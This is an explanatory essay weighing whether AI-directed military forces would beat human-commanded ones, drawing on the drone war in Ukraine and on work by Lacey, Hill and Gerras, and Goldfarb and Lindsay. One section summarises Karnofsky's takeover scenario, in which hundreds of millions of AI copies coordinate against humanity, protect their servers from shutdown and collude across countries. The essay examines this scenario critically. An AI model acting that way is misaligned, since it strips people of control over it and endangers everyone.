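# Would AI-directed military forces be harder to defeat than human-commanded ones, and what does distributed control change?

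## What an AI-directed force is and how forces are defeated

An AI-directed force is one in which software, not a human officer, decides what units do, whether those units are machines or soldiers. In a human-commanded force, people make those decisions, though software may advise them. The comparison has come to matter in practice since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because both armies now fly drones that can do part of their work without a pilot. Some soldiers and scholars expect an AI-directed force to beat a human-commanded one because machines do not panic, tire or hesitate. Others answer that such a force relies on links, data and software that an enemy can cut, deceive or corrupt. A third group holds that the outcome depends on whether control is centralized or distributed across the force.

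### Who fights, who decides, and where

A force's fighters can be people or machines, people or software can make its decisions, and those decisions can come from one place or many. These three features can vary separately, but the debate often conflates them. An army can use robots to fight while humans make every decision, and software could in principle command human soldiers.

Ukrainian forces did the former in December 2024 near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, when they attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those that survived returned behind Ukrainian lines. People controlled the machines remotely throughout, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies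 (CSIS). The machines feel no fear, but people command the force, so its success is not evidence of how well software would command.

In the opposite case, soldiers take orders from software. A program might tell an infantry platoon which trench to enter and when, much as dispatch software tells a delivery driver where to stop next. Stepanenko (2025) describes the nearest example in the present war in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, written for the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Ukrainian units share a cloud-based picture of the battlefield called Delta. An attached video-analysis program, Vezha, uses AI to help find targets in the footage and passes them to strike units. A crew that fires at whatever appears on its screen is partway to taking orders from software. But Stepanenko presents Delta as support for decisions, so the army that uses it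 remains human-commanded.

Control of a force can be centralised or distributed, a distinction older than AI. Under centralised control, one place decides for all units and sends them orders. Under distributed control, units decide for themselves or by agreement among themselves, and no single unit is essential to all the others. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, treat these as two ends of a spectrum defined by who holds the right to decide, and observe that most real armies mix the two.

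The best-known way for a human army to move towards the distributed end is mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the aim and let them choose how to reach it. A colonel using it might tell a company to keep the enemy off a bridge until nightfall and let the captain pick the positions, whereas a colonel who prefers centralised control would name the houses to occupy. Hepworth and colleagues trace the idea back about 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has made it its overall philosophy of command, although members differ a good deal in how far they follow it. Control under mission command is only partly distributed, because superiors still set the aim and the acceptable risk. Mission command is attractive because a captain who loses contact with the colonel still knows what the company is there to do.

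AI control can also be centralised or distributed. Under centralised control, a single server could assign a target to each of a hundred drones, and an enemy who destroyed the server would leave them all without orders. Under distributed control, each drone would carry its own software and find its own target, as the V2U, a small Russian attack drone, appears to do. If the drones also divided tasks among themselves and adapted together as some were lost, they would form a swarm. Press reports often use the word loosely for many drones flown at once, even if they don't coordinate in this way.

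A strike involves several decisions, and an army can hand some of them to software and keep the others. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis, a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance, which is onboard software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has usually chosen. The Lupynis's software can fly the last 500 metres. In the test that NPR's reporter watched, the pilot flew the drone towards a battered car, selected it as the target, and let go of the stick when a red flash showed that the software had locked on.

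The United States Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon more strictly, as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Using such weapons does not by itself make a force AI-directed. Officers spend much of their effort on the course of action, a proposed plan for which units do what, where and when. They decide which sector to reinforce, what to hold back and when to retreat. If a colonel plans an attack by a thousand drones that select their own targets, the force is still human-commanded.

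### Links and signals

Most drones in Ukraine depend on two kinds of signal. A radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and, usually, video from its camera back to the pilot. The drone also receives timed signals from several navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS system, and calculates its position from when they arrive. The satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground.

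Jamming drowns a radio or satellite signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. A pilot whose screen goes blank knows that something is wrong, but a spoofed drone may fly towards the wrong place while appearing to work normally.

To get around jamming, engineers can replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, or have the drone navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. Jamming is also a main reason why software has taken over parts of the pilot's job. Stepanenko reports that Ukrainian developers turned to image recognition because drones were losing the operator's signal before they reached their targets.

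### Four ways to lose

Whether one force is harder to defeat than another depends on what defeat means. A force can lose because its units are destroyed, its will to fight collapses, its command is paralyzed or it loses its supplies.

The simplest way to defeat a force is to destroy it, by killing soldiers or wrecking machines faster than they can be replaced. Hannibal's army did this to a larger Roman army in a single day at Cannae in 216 BC. How fast a force of machines can replace its losses depends more on factories than on recruitment and training.

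An army usually stops fighting well before the enemy has destroyed it, because its soldiers run, surrender or refuse orders. Russia still had millions of men under arms when its army began to dissolve in 1917. The argument that AI-directed forces would be harder to defeat looks strongest here, because a robot cannot desert. But any force has a government and a population behind it, and they can give up even if the machines at the front keep fighting.

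When command is paralysed, units remain intact and willing to fight but receive no useful orders. In May 1940 German armoured divisions reached the Channel ten days after the offensive began, while French headquarters sent orders for a front that no longer existed. Many French divisions had hardly fought. An enemy might paralyse an AI-directed force by jamming its links or destroying the computers that direct it. Corrupting the software would be worse, because the force would keep receiving orders, but they would be wrong.

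The last way to defeat a force is to cut off its supplies. The German Sixth Army surrendered at Stalingrad in early 1943 after aircraft failed to bring in enough food, fuel and ammunition. Machines need power, spare parts and chips instead of food, and many of those chips come from abroad. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study by Kateryna Bondar, examined 705 AI-related components identified in Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies with headquarters in the United States. Target-recognition software also needs a supply of fresh combat data. It loses accuracy as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys unless engineers keep retraining it on that data, according to CSIS's earlier work on Ukraine.

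One force is therefore harder to defeat than another of similar cost if an enemy must spend more to beat it by whichever of these routes is cheapest. An army of machines that never panics gains little if a few jammers can paralyse it. One route can also lead to another, because troops who get no orders lose heart and units without fuel are easy to destroy. Comparing forces by only one route, as much writing about fearless robots does, can lead to the wrong conclusion about which is harder to defeat.

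### How far war is AI-directed today

In June 2025 Stepanenko judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. The technology was unreliable. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested image-guided drones for almost two years still called them "raw" in May 2025 and said the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Both armies were putting their effort into fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and worked. By CSIS's figures, Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

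There was already an exception to that baseline. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that navigated visually by the terrain and needed no operator to approve the strike. Ten months later, Bondar's study for CSIS concluded that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts who took captured V2Us apart found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. This is good evidence that nobody was steering, but weaker evidence of how well the software picks its targets. Bondar concludes that Russia has achieved "functional independence at the tactical edge" but not comprehensive autonomy.

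The best-documented single case is a drone explosion that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which The Insider dates to 6 July 2026. The New York Times investigated and published its findings in August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises those findings. Russian operators launched a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, towards the petrol station, and onboard software then selected the exact aim point without anyone's approval. The drone was one of about half a dozen flying together, none of which gave off radio traffic. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Because the Russians had not encrypted the computer modules, investigators could read the stored terrain images and the list of objects, including propane tanks, that developers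 had trained the software to attack.

Experts disagree about what to call this. Bondar told the newspaper that it was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, a September 2026 overview by a weapons specialist, calls it partial autonomy, because people had picked the general target area. Both descriptions fit the facts, since the label depends on whether the decision was the people's choice of area or the software's choice of object within it. McAuliffe writes that Ukrainian Defence Ministry guidelines require a person to verify the target before the final attack, while Russia counts it as human control if someone can set the parameters or switch the system off.

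Ukraine has tried weapons of this sort itself. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a one-off test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers died. McAuliffe says it is unclear whether these drones selected their own targets, because engineers had reportedly pre-programmed them. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has also spoken of recent tests of a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. McAuliffe notes that reliable numbers do not exist, but that AI-guided drones of every type seem to make up a small share of the millions both sides have deployed.

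AI direction is less advanced in swarms than in single weapons. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, said in an interview on 15 July 2026 that swarming software "exists, but it is not combat proven yet" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, Janes). He meant software that coordinates several drones to strike a target at once with no operator involved. By that definition, the Russians were not using swarms. They launch hundreds of drones together, but over a flight of 200 kilometres the drones spread out and arrive at different times, which gives the defenders time to react. Pavlenko also doesn't count the weekly mass attacks on Ukrainian cities, which combine drones with ballistic missiles, as swarming.

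Pavlenko's statement seems to conflict with Bondar's account of V2U drones that use visual markings for "swarm-like coordination". Stepanenko mentions wings painted in different colours so that the drones can recognise one another. The accounts can both be true, because drones that track their neighbours by colour are flying as a group, but nobody has shown that they divide up targets or change the plan when one is lost. Pavlenko's statement is the safer guide to what swarms have done in combat, though it mainly concerns the Russian side and dates from July.

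People still command above the level of the single weapon. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes the Russian military as applying AI selectively, by adapting models that developers elsewhere have released for anyone to download. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, expects this to change soon. In October 2026, NPR reported Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as the following year. He was a little more cautious in the original speech, given to the United Nations on 23 September. According to the Ukrainian news site Главком's *Зеленський заявив, що війну треба завершити до втручання штучного інтелекту* (2026), he spoke of a real likelihood that AI, "and not only people", would begin to make such decisions, and called for peace before that point. Zelenskyy was arguing for an end to the war when he made this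 forecast, but his army is also testing the weapons.

No complete AI-directed army has fought yet, so there is only partial evidence on whether one would be harder to defeat. Remotely steered robots remove fear from the front line, but a human still commands them. Self-targeting drones operate without a link to a pilot, but only for one flight and on a plan made by people. Neither has had to hold ground for a month or decide when to give it up.

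## The case that machine forces would be harder to defeat

Because no complete AI-directed army has fought, the argument for one starts from the qualities of machines and software rather than from a record of victories. Its supporters seldom set out all the parts together. At its strongest it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines keep fighting where people freeze or flee.
2. Software decides faster than officers can.
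3. An army can copy its best commander to every unit.
4. Losing machines costs money, not lives, so a force of machines can accept losses that would stop an army of people.
5. Therefore a human-commanded force of similar means loses.

The premises about fear and losses apply to the fighters, and those about speed and copying apply to command. An army can field fearless, replaceable robots and keep its human officers, as Ukraine did near Lyptsi. If both sides field robots, the AI-directed side has to get its advantage from command.

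### Fear and losses

A frightened or exhausted machine gunner may stop shooting under shellfire, but a robot will keep firing until something breaks it. The size of this advantage depends on how much fear and exhaustion weaken human forces in practice. Exhaustion also affects headquarters, which favours AI command as well as robot fighters. Webtekno's *Eski CIA Başkanından Çarpıcı Öngörü*, a Turkish report from October 2026, describes a podcast interview in which David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, speaks of AI staff officers that never sleep, eat or take a break. He thinks networks of AI could be commanding sensors and weapons by 2030.

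Fear can also help an army, because soldiers who flee a position they can't hold may fight again later. Robots that stay will be lost unless their software can judge when to retreat. The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* (2024) links AI's lack of a survival instinct to war games in which language models escalated conflicts more readily than people did. That link is a guess, since a model can escalate for many other reasons, but fearlessness doesn't guarantee good judgement.

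Evidence from Ukraine gives some support to the premise about losses. The Royal United Services Institute, a British research centre, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to *Ghost in the Machine* (2025). Zelenskyy responded by aiming for a million new ones in 2024. Replacing 10,000 soldiers a month would have required recruiting and training people while keeping the public's consent. A damaged machine also doesn't need rescuing, as the Libertarian Institute's *Ethics and the Automation of Warfare* (2025) points out, so no one has to put a rescue crew at risk.

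But people flew most of those drones, so human-commanded forces already have this advantage. A side that relies on machines may also run out of money before its opponent runs short of soldiers, if the opponent can destroy each machine for less than it cost to build. And human losses don't always stop a government. Russia has kept attacking in Ukraine despite enormous casualties.

### Lacey's claim about people in the loop

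The boldest recent case for AI command is *Humanity's Last Order*, an essay by James Lacey, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, published in Small Wars Journal on 24 August 2026. Lacey predicts that in wars after 2030, AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early battles. He also predicts that any military that requires people to approve the AI's actions, or even has them supervise and intervene, will lose.

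A person is in the loop if the software can't act without their approval. A person on the loop watches the software act and can step in. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, describes a further stage in which people fall off the loop because they can no longer keep up.

Lacey's prediction depends on AI first becoming artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this he means models that perform every cognitive task at least as well as people and keep improving themselves without human help. Zweibelson thought in 2023 that AGI was decades away, if it was possible at all. Lacey doubles the most pessimistic forecast from leading figures in the AI industry and still gets AGI by 2035.

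Lacey adds that it will make little difference to military planners if AGI comes late or never, because a version specialised for war is inevitable and might arrive before Christmas. The military has recorded enough exercises, tests and simulations to train one. This is a much weaker basis for the argument, because a system trained on simulations may know only what they contain, whereas a general system could in principle handle whatever the enemy invents. Lacey himself warns that even AGI might collapse when it meets something outside its training data.

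In the war he describes, software agents attack the enemy's networks in the first seconds while thousands of drone swarms cross the front. Some drones are sent only to be shot down and report what hit them, so that the next wave can target it. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 attacking the first, agents travelling with the swarm reassign some of the other 9,000. If the enemy destroys most of the swarm, an agent higher up can send drones from elsewhere. People decide whether to start the war and write the commander's intent, a statement of aims and limits that might run to tens of thousands of pages. The software agents then carry out that intent, as captains do under mission command.

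Lacey doesn't expect this to abolish armies. The loser might refuse to give up, or both sides might run out of drones and missiles before either had won. Soldiers would then have to take and hold the ground, with AI to help them.

His evidence for speed comes from forces that people still command. He reports that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, made targeting five times faster, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude made it ten times faster again. The United States could then plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Yet Webtekno reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the American forces in the region, says people always make the final decision to fire. The campaign is good evidence that software can speed up a human-commanded force. It doesn't show whether such a force would lose to an AI-directed one, because Iran didn't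 have one.

Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, made a similar claim in December 2023: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose" (U.S. Air Force, *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*). He was willing to let people supervise the AI, but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene.

### How officers become the bottleneck

Lacey says little about what happens inside a headquarters that can't keep up. An earlier essay by two US Army War College professors, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (Hill and Gerras, 2024), describes how a force that keeps people in the loop breaks down. It appeared on 12 September 2024 in War Room, the college's online journal, as the second essay in a three-part series.

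The title comes from an episode of the American television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and a friend have to wrap chocolates passing on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they can't wrap them all, so they hide the rest in their mouths, hats and clothes. Their supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through and orders the belt sped up further.

According to Hill and Gerras, more sensors, autonomous machines and connections between them produce more decisions for officers to make, at a pace the enemy sets. Decisions queue up, and each delay makes the next one worse because the officer is working from older information. Officers get tired, and they decide badly, late or not at all.

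They could ask for help, but everyone else is overloaded too. They could give up, which military culture discourages. Hill and Gerras therefore expect them to improvise, and give three examples:

- **Bundling decisions.** An officer who should approve 50 strikes one by one approves them as a single package, without knowing much about what is in it.
- **Deferring to the software.** The officer accepts each recommendation after a glance. The software has become the decision-maker, although its designers meant it only to advise.
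- **Altering the settings.** The officer lowers the priority of some decisions, allows more time for others, asks for shorter summaries or lets the software handle more cases by itself.

Each shortcut clears the queue but causes problems later. Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems with closely linked parts are prone to accidents because small errors spread quickly. An officer who delays one class of decision, for example, may upset the timing of attacks that other officers have planned. People remain formally in charge, but nobody knows who is making which decisions.

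Their best evidence is Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used to select people as bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer said there were always another 36,000 targets waiting. Another reported spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Lacey cites the 20 seconds as all the time commanders had, but in the words Hill and Gerras quote, the officer chose to spend that long to get through the work.

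Lavender is strong evidence that people will defer to software when it produces more work than they can check, which supports Hill and Gerras on how officers behave. It is much weaker evidence that slower forces lose, because the software created the queue of targets, and an army that had taken longer over each one would not obviously have lost the war.

Their mechanism also leaves room for a remedy short of full AI command. An army could have its officers set only the area, the permitted targets and the time limit, and leave the rest to the machines. Hill and Gerras object that this would be human supervision presented as human control. Their complaint about honesty is fair, but it doesn't show that such a force would fight badly. Perrow's warning also applies to a force run wholly by software, whose parts would be just as closely linked and would react to one another faster than anyone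 could interrupt.

Breaking Defense (2024) notes that Pentagon policy has never required a person in the loop for decisions to use lethal force, contrary to what Hill and Gerras write. It adds that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have long had fully automatic modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

### When faster decisions help

The argument from speed is strongest for missile defense systems such as Patriot and Aegis. A missile may leave its target only seconds to respond, and human thinking can take up much of that time. Decisions usually take up a much smaller share of the time in a ground offensive. If planning an attack takes an hour and moving the troops takes eleven, software that plans instantly shortens the operation from twelve hours to eleven.

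Speed also helps little if the decisions are poor. Suppose that each good order gains a kilometre and each bad one loses a kilometre. An officer who gives ten orders a day and gets seven right gains four kilometres. Software that gives a hundred orders and gets 55 right gains ten, although it is wrong much more often than the officer. If it gets only 45 right, it loses ten, and working faster would increase the loss. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 feared something like this. A target list that grows faster than anyone can check it may contain more mistakes.

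The software's gain also depends on its orders getting through. If jamming blocks nine in ten of them in the good case, the gain falls from ten kilometres to one. The officer's radio is no safer from jamming, but a captain under mission command can carry on without it. Software can do the same only if it runs on the machines at the front.

AI commanders do make mistakes, despite what enthusiasts sometimes claim, but the argument only requires them to make fewer or less serious ones than the officers on the other side. Kendall made a similar point in July 2026, in remarks reported by Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026). He said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, it should decide, but that "you got to be confident of that". In the last essay of their series, Hill and Gerras set a higher standard, that AI should beat the best human experts in realistic tests.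 That standard is sensible for buying such a system, but an AI could win most battles without meeting it, because few armies have commanders that good in every headquarters.

There is some evidence that software can meet the lower standard in planning. In a US Air Force trial, AI produced courses of action rated 97 per cent viable, against 48 per cent for human planners, although *The Machine Staff*, in War on the Rocks, reports that the vendor had prepared the data beforehand. An article in Military Strategy Magazine, which discusses experiments at the Army War College, expresses doubt that language models are yet suited to planning whole campaigns.

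A force that makes fewer errors may not be safer if people trust it too much. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article for the Chinese military's official newspaper, Rong and Hu (2025) accept that AGI would make fewer mistakes than people in operations, but worry that this could make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. Both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the Chinese military's first large computer war-gaming system.

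### Copying the best commander

A human army can't spread its talent evenly. While Napoleon fought at Waterloo in 1815, about a third of his army was some miles away under Marshal Grouchy, who heard the guns and decided not to march towards them. Napoleon might have chosen differently in his place. If software could command as well as the best general, each detachment could have its own copy, and a lesson that one copy learned could be shared with all the others.

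The first essay in the War Room series, *Meat Versus Machines*, explains why good human commanders are scarce. Gerras and Hill (2024) cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that people develop reliable intuition only in a fairly predictable environment, with repeated practice and quick, clear feedback. War rarely provides any of these conditions, and it often kills people who make mistakes, whereas software can survive its errors and learn from them.

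It still needs clear feedback, however, which is as scarce in war for software as it is for officers. Developers can run millions of simulated battles instead, but the software will learn the right lessons only if those battles resemble real ones.

Chinese researchers have tried to copy commanders more literally. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University that imitates the experience, thinking and personality of human officers, including their flaws. It has had supreme command over all branches of the armed forces in computer war games. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* reports that it can take on the style of different generals, such as Peng Dehuai, who took risks, and Lin Biao, who avoided them. Imitating Peng's appetite for risk does not mean it can match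 his ability to win.

The researchers keep the virtual commander in the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its forces. War on the Rocks reported in 2026 that the Chinese military's newspaper still insists that final authority belongs to a human commander. China's position is in tension with Hill and Gerras's prediction that China and Russia would be especially keen on AI command, partly because their working-age populations are shrinking and their rulers fear coups. Rulers who fear their generals may also be reluctant to give software control of the army.

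Copying has two further drawbacks. First, the best AI commander may need far more computing power than a small drone can carry, so it would have to run on distant servers and send its orders by radio, which brings back the problem of jamming. Second, identical copies make the same mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the variety of minds that lets people notice what a shared model has missed. Suppose an AI commander errs in one battle in ten and human captains err in one in five. The AI is better on average, but a trick that works against one copy may work against all of them at once.

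### Software in command of soldiers

The four premises fit together best when both the fighters and the commander are machines. But the ethicists Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict that future teams will be "minotaurs", in which AI directs people. Many military thinkers instead imagine "centaurs", in which a human directs powerful machines.

Their reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can already pick out targets by combining drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, but machines struggle to move through mud and rubble, load guns or clear a building. Civilian firms have reached the same arrangement. In Amazon's warehouses, software directs workers to the items they need to collect. It also decides where goods are stored, so the workers couldn't find them without it.

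An army might come under machine direction gradually. A soldier wears a headset that marks threats and suggests where to move. The software is usually right, and it draws on more cameras and sensors than the soldier can see, so ignoring it becomes dangerous for the whole squad. In time, the soldier treats its advice as an order. Sparrow and Henschke argue that as battles speed up, minotaurs (teams in which machines direct humans) will beat centaurs (teams in which humans direct machines), and armies will have a strong incentive to adopt minotaurs.

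If they are right, half the premises of the case for AI direction fail. Soldiers who take orders from software can still panic, tire and die, so the force would have to win through better and faster command alone. It might also face a new morale problem. Sparrow and Henschke ask whether machines could respect the people they send to their deaths, and whom grieving parents could hold responsible. They treat these as ethical questions, but soldiers who share such doubts may not obey.

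The prediction is strongest for land warfare. Sparrow and Henschke accept that flying is much easier to automate, and the use of ground robots at Lyptsi suggests that robots can already do some infantry work when people steer them. Sparrow and Henschke also observe that the label depends on which level of command one considers, since an AI squad leader could answer to a human colonel, and an AI general to an elected government.

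### AI that serves no human side

Lacey assumes that the software will keep pursuing the aims its commanders give it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered the opposite case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks what would happen if AI systems around the world worked together to overthrow humanity. He uses "defeat" to mean that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

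He doesn't assume that the AI is cleverer than people. He supposes that around 2036 a company trains the first system able to do any job a person could do remotely from a computer. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so the company could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, so their numbers would keep growing.

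In the most extreme version of the argument from copying, numbers make up for a lack of genius. An AI force with no humans on its side also has no government or public that might give up.

Karnofsky thinks people could make things harder for the AIs by trying to switch off their servers, but that so many copies would probably find a way to protect themselves, especially if the systems people turned to for help sided with the AIs. He also argues that rival countries' AIs would not hold one another in check if they preferred to cooperate. Both arguments depend on worldwide coordination among AIs, which Karnofsky assumes at the start of the essay and leaves to later essays to defend. His figures are also for the number of AI copies, not the weapons they would have. Hundreds of millions of copies could plan a campaign, but they would need robots, weapons or human allies to fight it, and they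 would at first depend on computers that people own and power stations that people run.

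## The case that human command would still win

Many scholars who doubt that software could run a war accept that it works faster than officers and never tires. Some argue that software predicts well but cannot supply the judgement war needs. Others make the more modest claim that officers assisted by software would beat either officers or software alone. Both groups would keep people in command and use AI to advise them.

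### Prediction and judgement

The best-known argument about judgement comes from Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, a political scientist. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. They had already set out the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

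A decision can be divided into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using the information at hand to fill in what is missing, such as working out that a blurred shape is a tank. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, gives the example that an AI can forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the bother of carrying an umbrella.

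Suppose a drone films vans and radio aerials at a farm behind enemy lines, and a colonel has to decide whether to shell it. Software compares the footage with thousands of earlier cases and predicts an 80 per cent chance that the farm holds an enemy headquarters and a 20 per cent chance that it holds civilians taking shelter.

Whether 80 per cent is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose destroying a headquarters is worth 10 points, killing civilians loses *c* points, and holding fire is worth nothing. If *p* is the probability that the target is a headquarters, firing has an expected value of 10*p* − *c*(1 − *p*), so the colonel should fire only if *p* is greater than *c*/(10 + *c*). If the colonel sets *c* at 20, the threshold is 67 per cent and 80 per cent is enough to fire, but if *c* is 90, the threshold is 90 per cent and the colonel should wait. Better software could improve the estimate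 of *p*, but no one can work out what *c* should be from footage of farms.

A person doesn't have to approve every shot, because the army's leaders could choose *c* once and let software apply it to a thousand farms. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines can take over a decision when people can specify the judgement in advance. The difficulty comes when the stakes change. If peace talks began an hour ago, or the enemy has moved prisoners to the farm, somebody has to notice that yesterday's *c* is now wrong.

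How far software can go therefore depends on how much good data it has and how clear the goals are. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work accordingly:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Software can take over (logistics, administration) | Software is risky (choosing targets) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and software work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

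They expect most fighting to involve poor data and difficult judgement. They also expect the demand for judgement to rise as prediction becomes easier, because someone must decide what to do about each new forecast. Even a corporal would have to recognise when a system's data had become unreliable, and perhaps reprogram the system.

Goldfarb and Lindsay, drawing on the British scholar Anthony King, describe a commander's essential tasks as defining the mission, managing operations and motivating the troops. They think AI can help manage operations but can do little to define the mission, and cannot replace leaders who give people a reason to fight. This last limit matters little if the troops are robots, but much more if AI commands human soldiers, as Sparrow and Henschke expect.

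### An enemy who changes the problem

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that AI has done well in business because automation works where institutions keep a task stable. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and billing because it has standard maps, records of millions of trips and customers who want much the same thing each day. Laws and shared technical standards keep these conditions steady. In war, no court or police force makes the enemy behave predictably, and the enemy has good reason not to.

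Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that favour machine learning, listed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include a large stock of past examples, clear feedback and a task that changes slowly. War meets few of the eight. The closest match is tolerance for error, since armies often miss their targets and carry on. If AI speeds up war, as its supporters expect, the task will also change faster and be harder for the AI to learn.

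A stable setting, such as a flight simulator, can help AI a great deal. In American trials in 2020, a program beat a human fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, but it received perfect information about the opposing aircraft's position, which a real enemy would try to hide.

Lindsay accepts that a drone swarm might quickly defeat a present-day infantry company, but thinks the company would probably adapt, perhaps by using new decoys or moving to ground where the drones work badly. An enemy facing robots might also avoid them and attack civilians, spread the war to other regions or drag it out. Lindsay thinks robots could encourage this, because an army that risks only machines doesn't show how much its country is willing to suffer to win, so the enemy looks for another way to find out.

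Preparing software for an enemy's surprises is an old problem. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The programmers would have had to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys looked like, and the Soviets could have changed them on the day of an attack. Armies usually repair software during a war. Parnas recalled that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls, and today armies bring programmers from technology firms into their headquarters. But a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would have left no time for repairs.

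Parnas was right about the danger of untested assumptions, but Patriot and Aegis show that automatic defences can be useful against more limited threats. A ground war also lasts long enough for engineers to retrain the software.

Surprise hurts human commanders too. The French generals of 1940 had experience, education and plenty of staff officers, but the Germans beat them by attacking in a way they hadn't prepared for. Lindsay's argument favours human command only if people adapt to new problems faster than software does. He gives good reasons to expect people to adapt faster than software that learns from a fixed set of examples, but much less reason to expect them to adapt faster than software that can reason about situations it hasn't seen before.

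### Making sense of what one sees

*Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (Johnson, 2022) gives a fuller account of what people might do better. In the OODA loop, a model of decision-making by the American military thinker John Boyd, a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. Johnson argues that Boyd cared most about orientation, which for Boyd meant making sense of new information in the light of experience and culture, although soldiers often treat the loop as a race to complete the cycle first.

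Enemy trucks leaving a town at night could mean that the garrison is retreating, that fresh troops are relieving it, or that the enemy is setting a trap. An officer judges which is most likely partly from what they know about the enemy commander.

Johnson thinks machine learning can find patterns in old data but lacks this wider understanding. He also doubts that armies could confine the risk by limiting AI to small, tactical decisions, since a minor clash can have political consequences. A drone that fires across a border, for example, may start a second war.

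Goldfarb and Lindsay treat orientation as mainly a matter of prediction, which software does well, whereas Johnson treats it as the part that most needs a person. If interpreting the trucks is prediction, better software could take it over, leaving people only to decide what matters. Johnson also claims too little for people to support his conclusion. He grants that their decisions in war are far from perfect and says that their experience, emotions and luck give them "a sporting chance", which may not be enough to beat a good machine.

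### Officers and software together

The view that people and software do best together draws heavily on chess. Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, developed a form of the game in which people play with the help of computers. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2005 open tournament of this kind, in which two amateurs using three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed the amateurs' success to their skill in "coaching" the computers.

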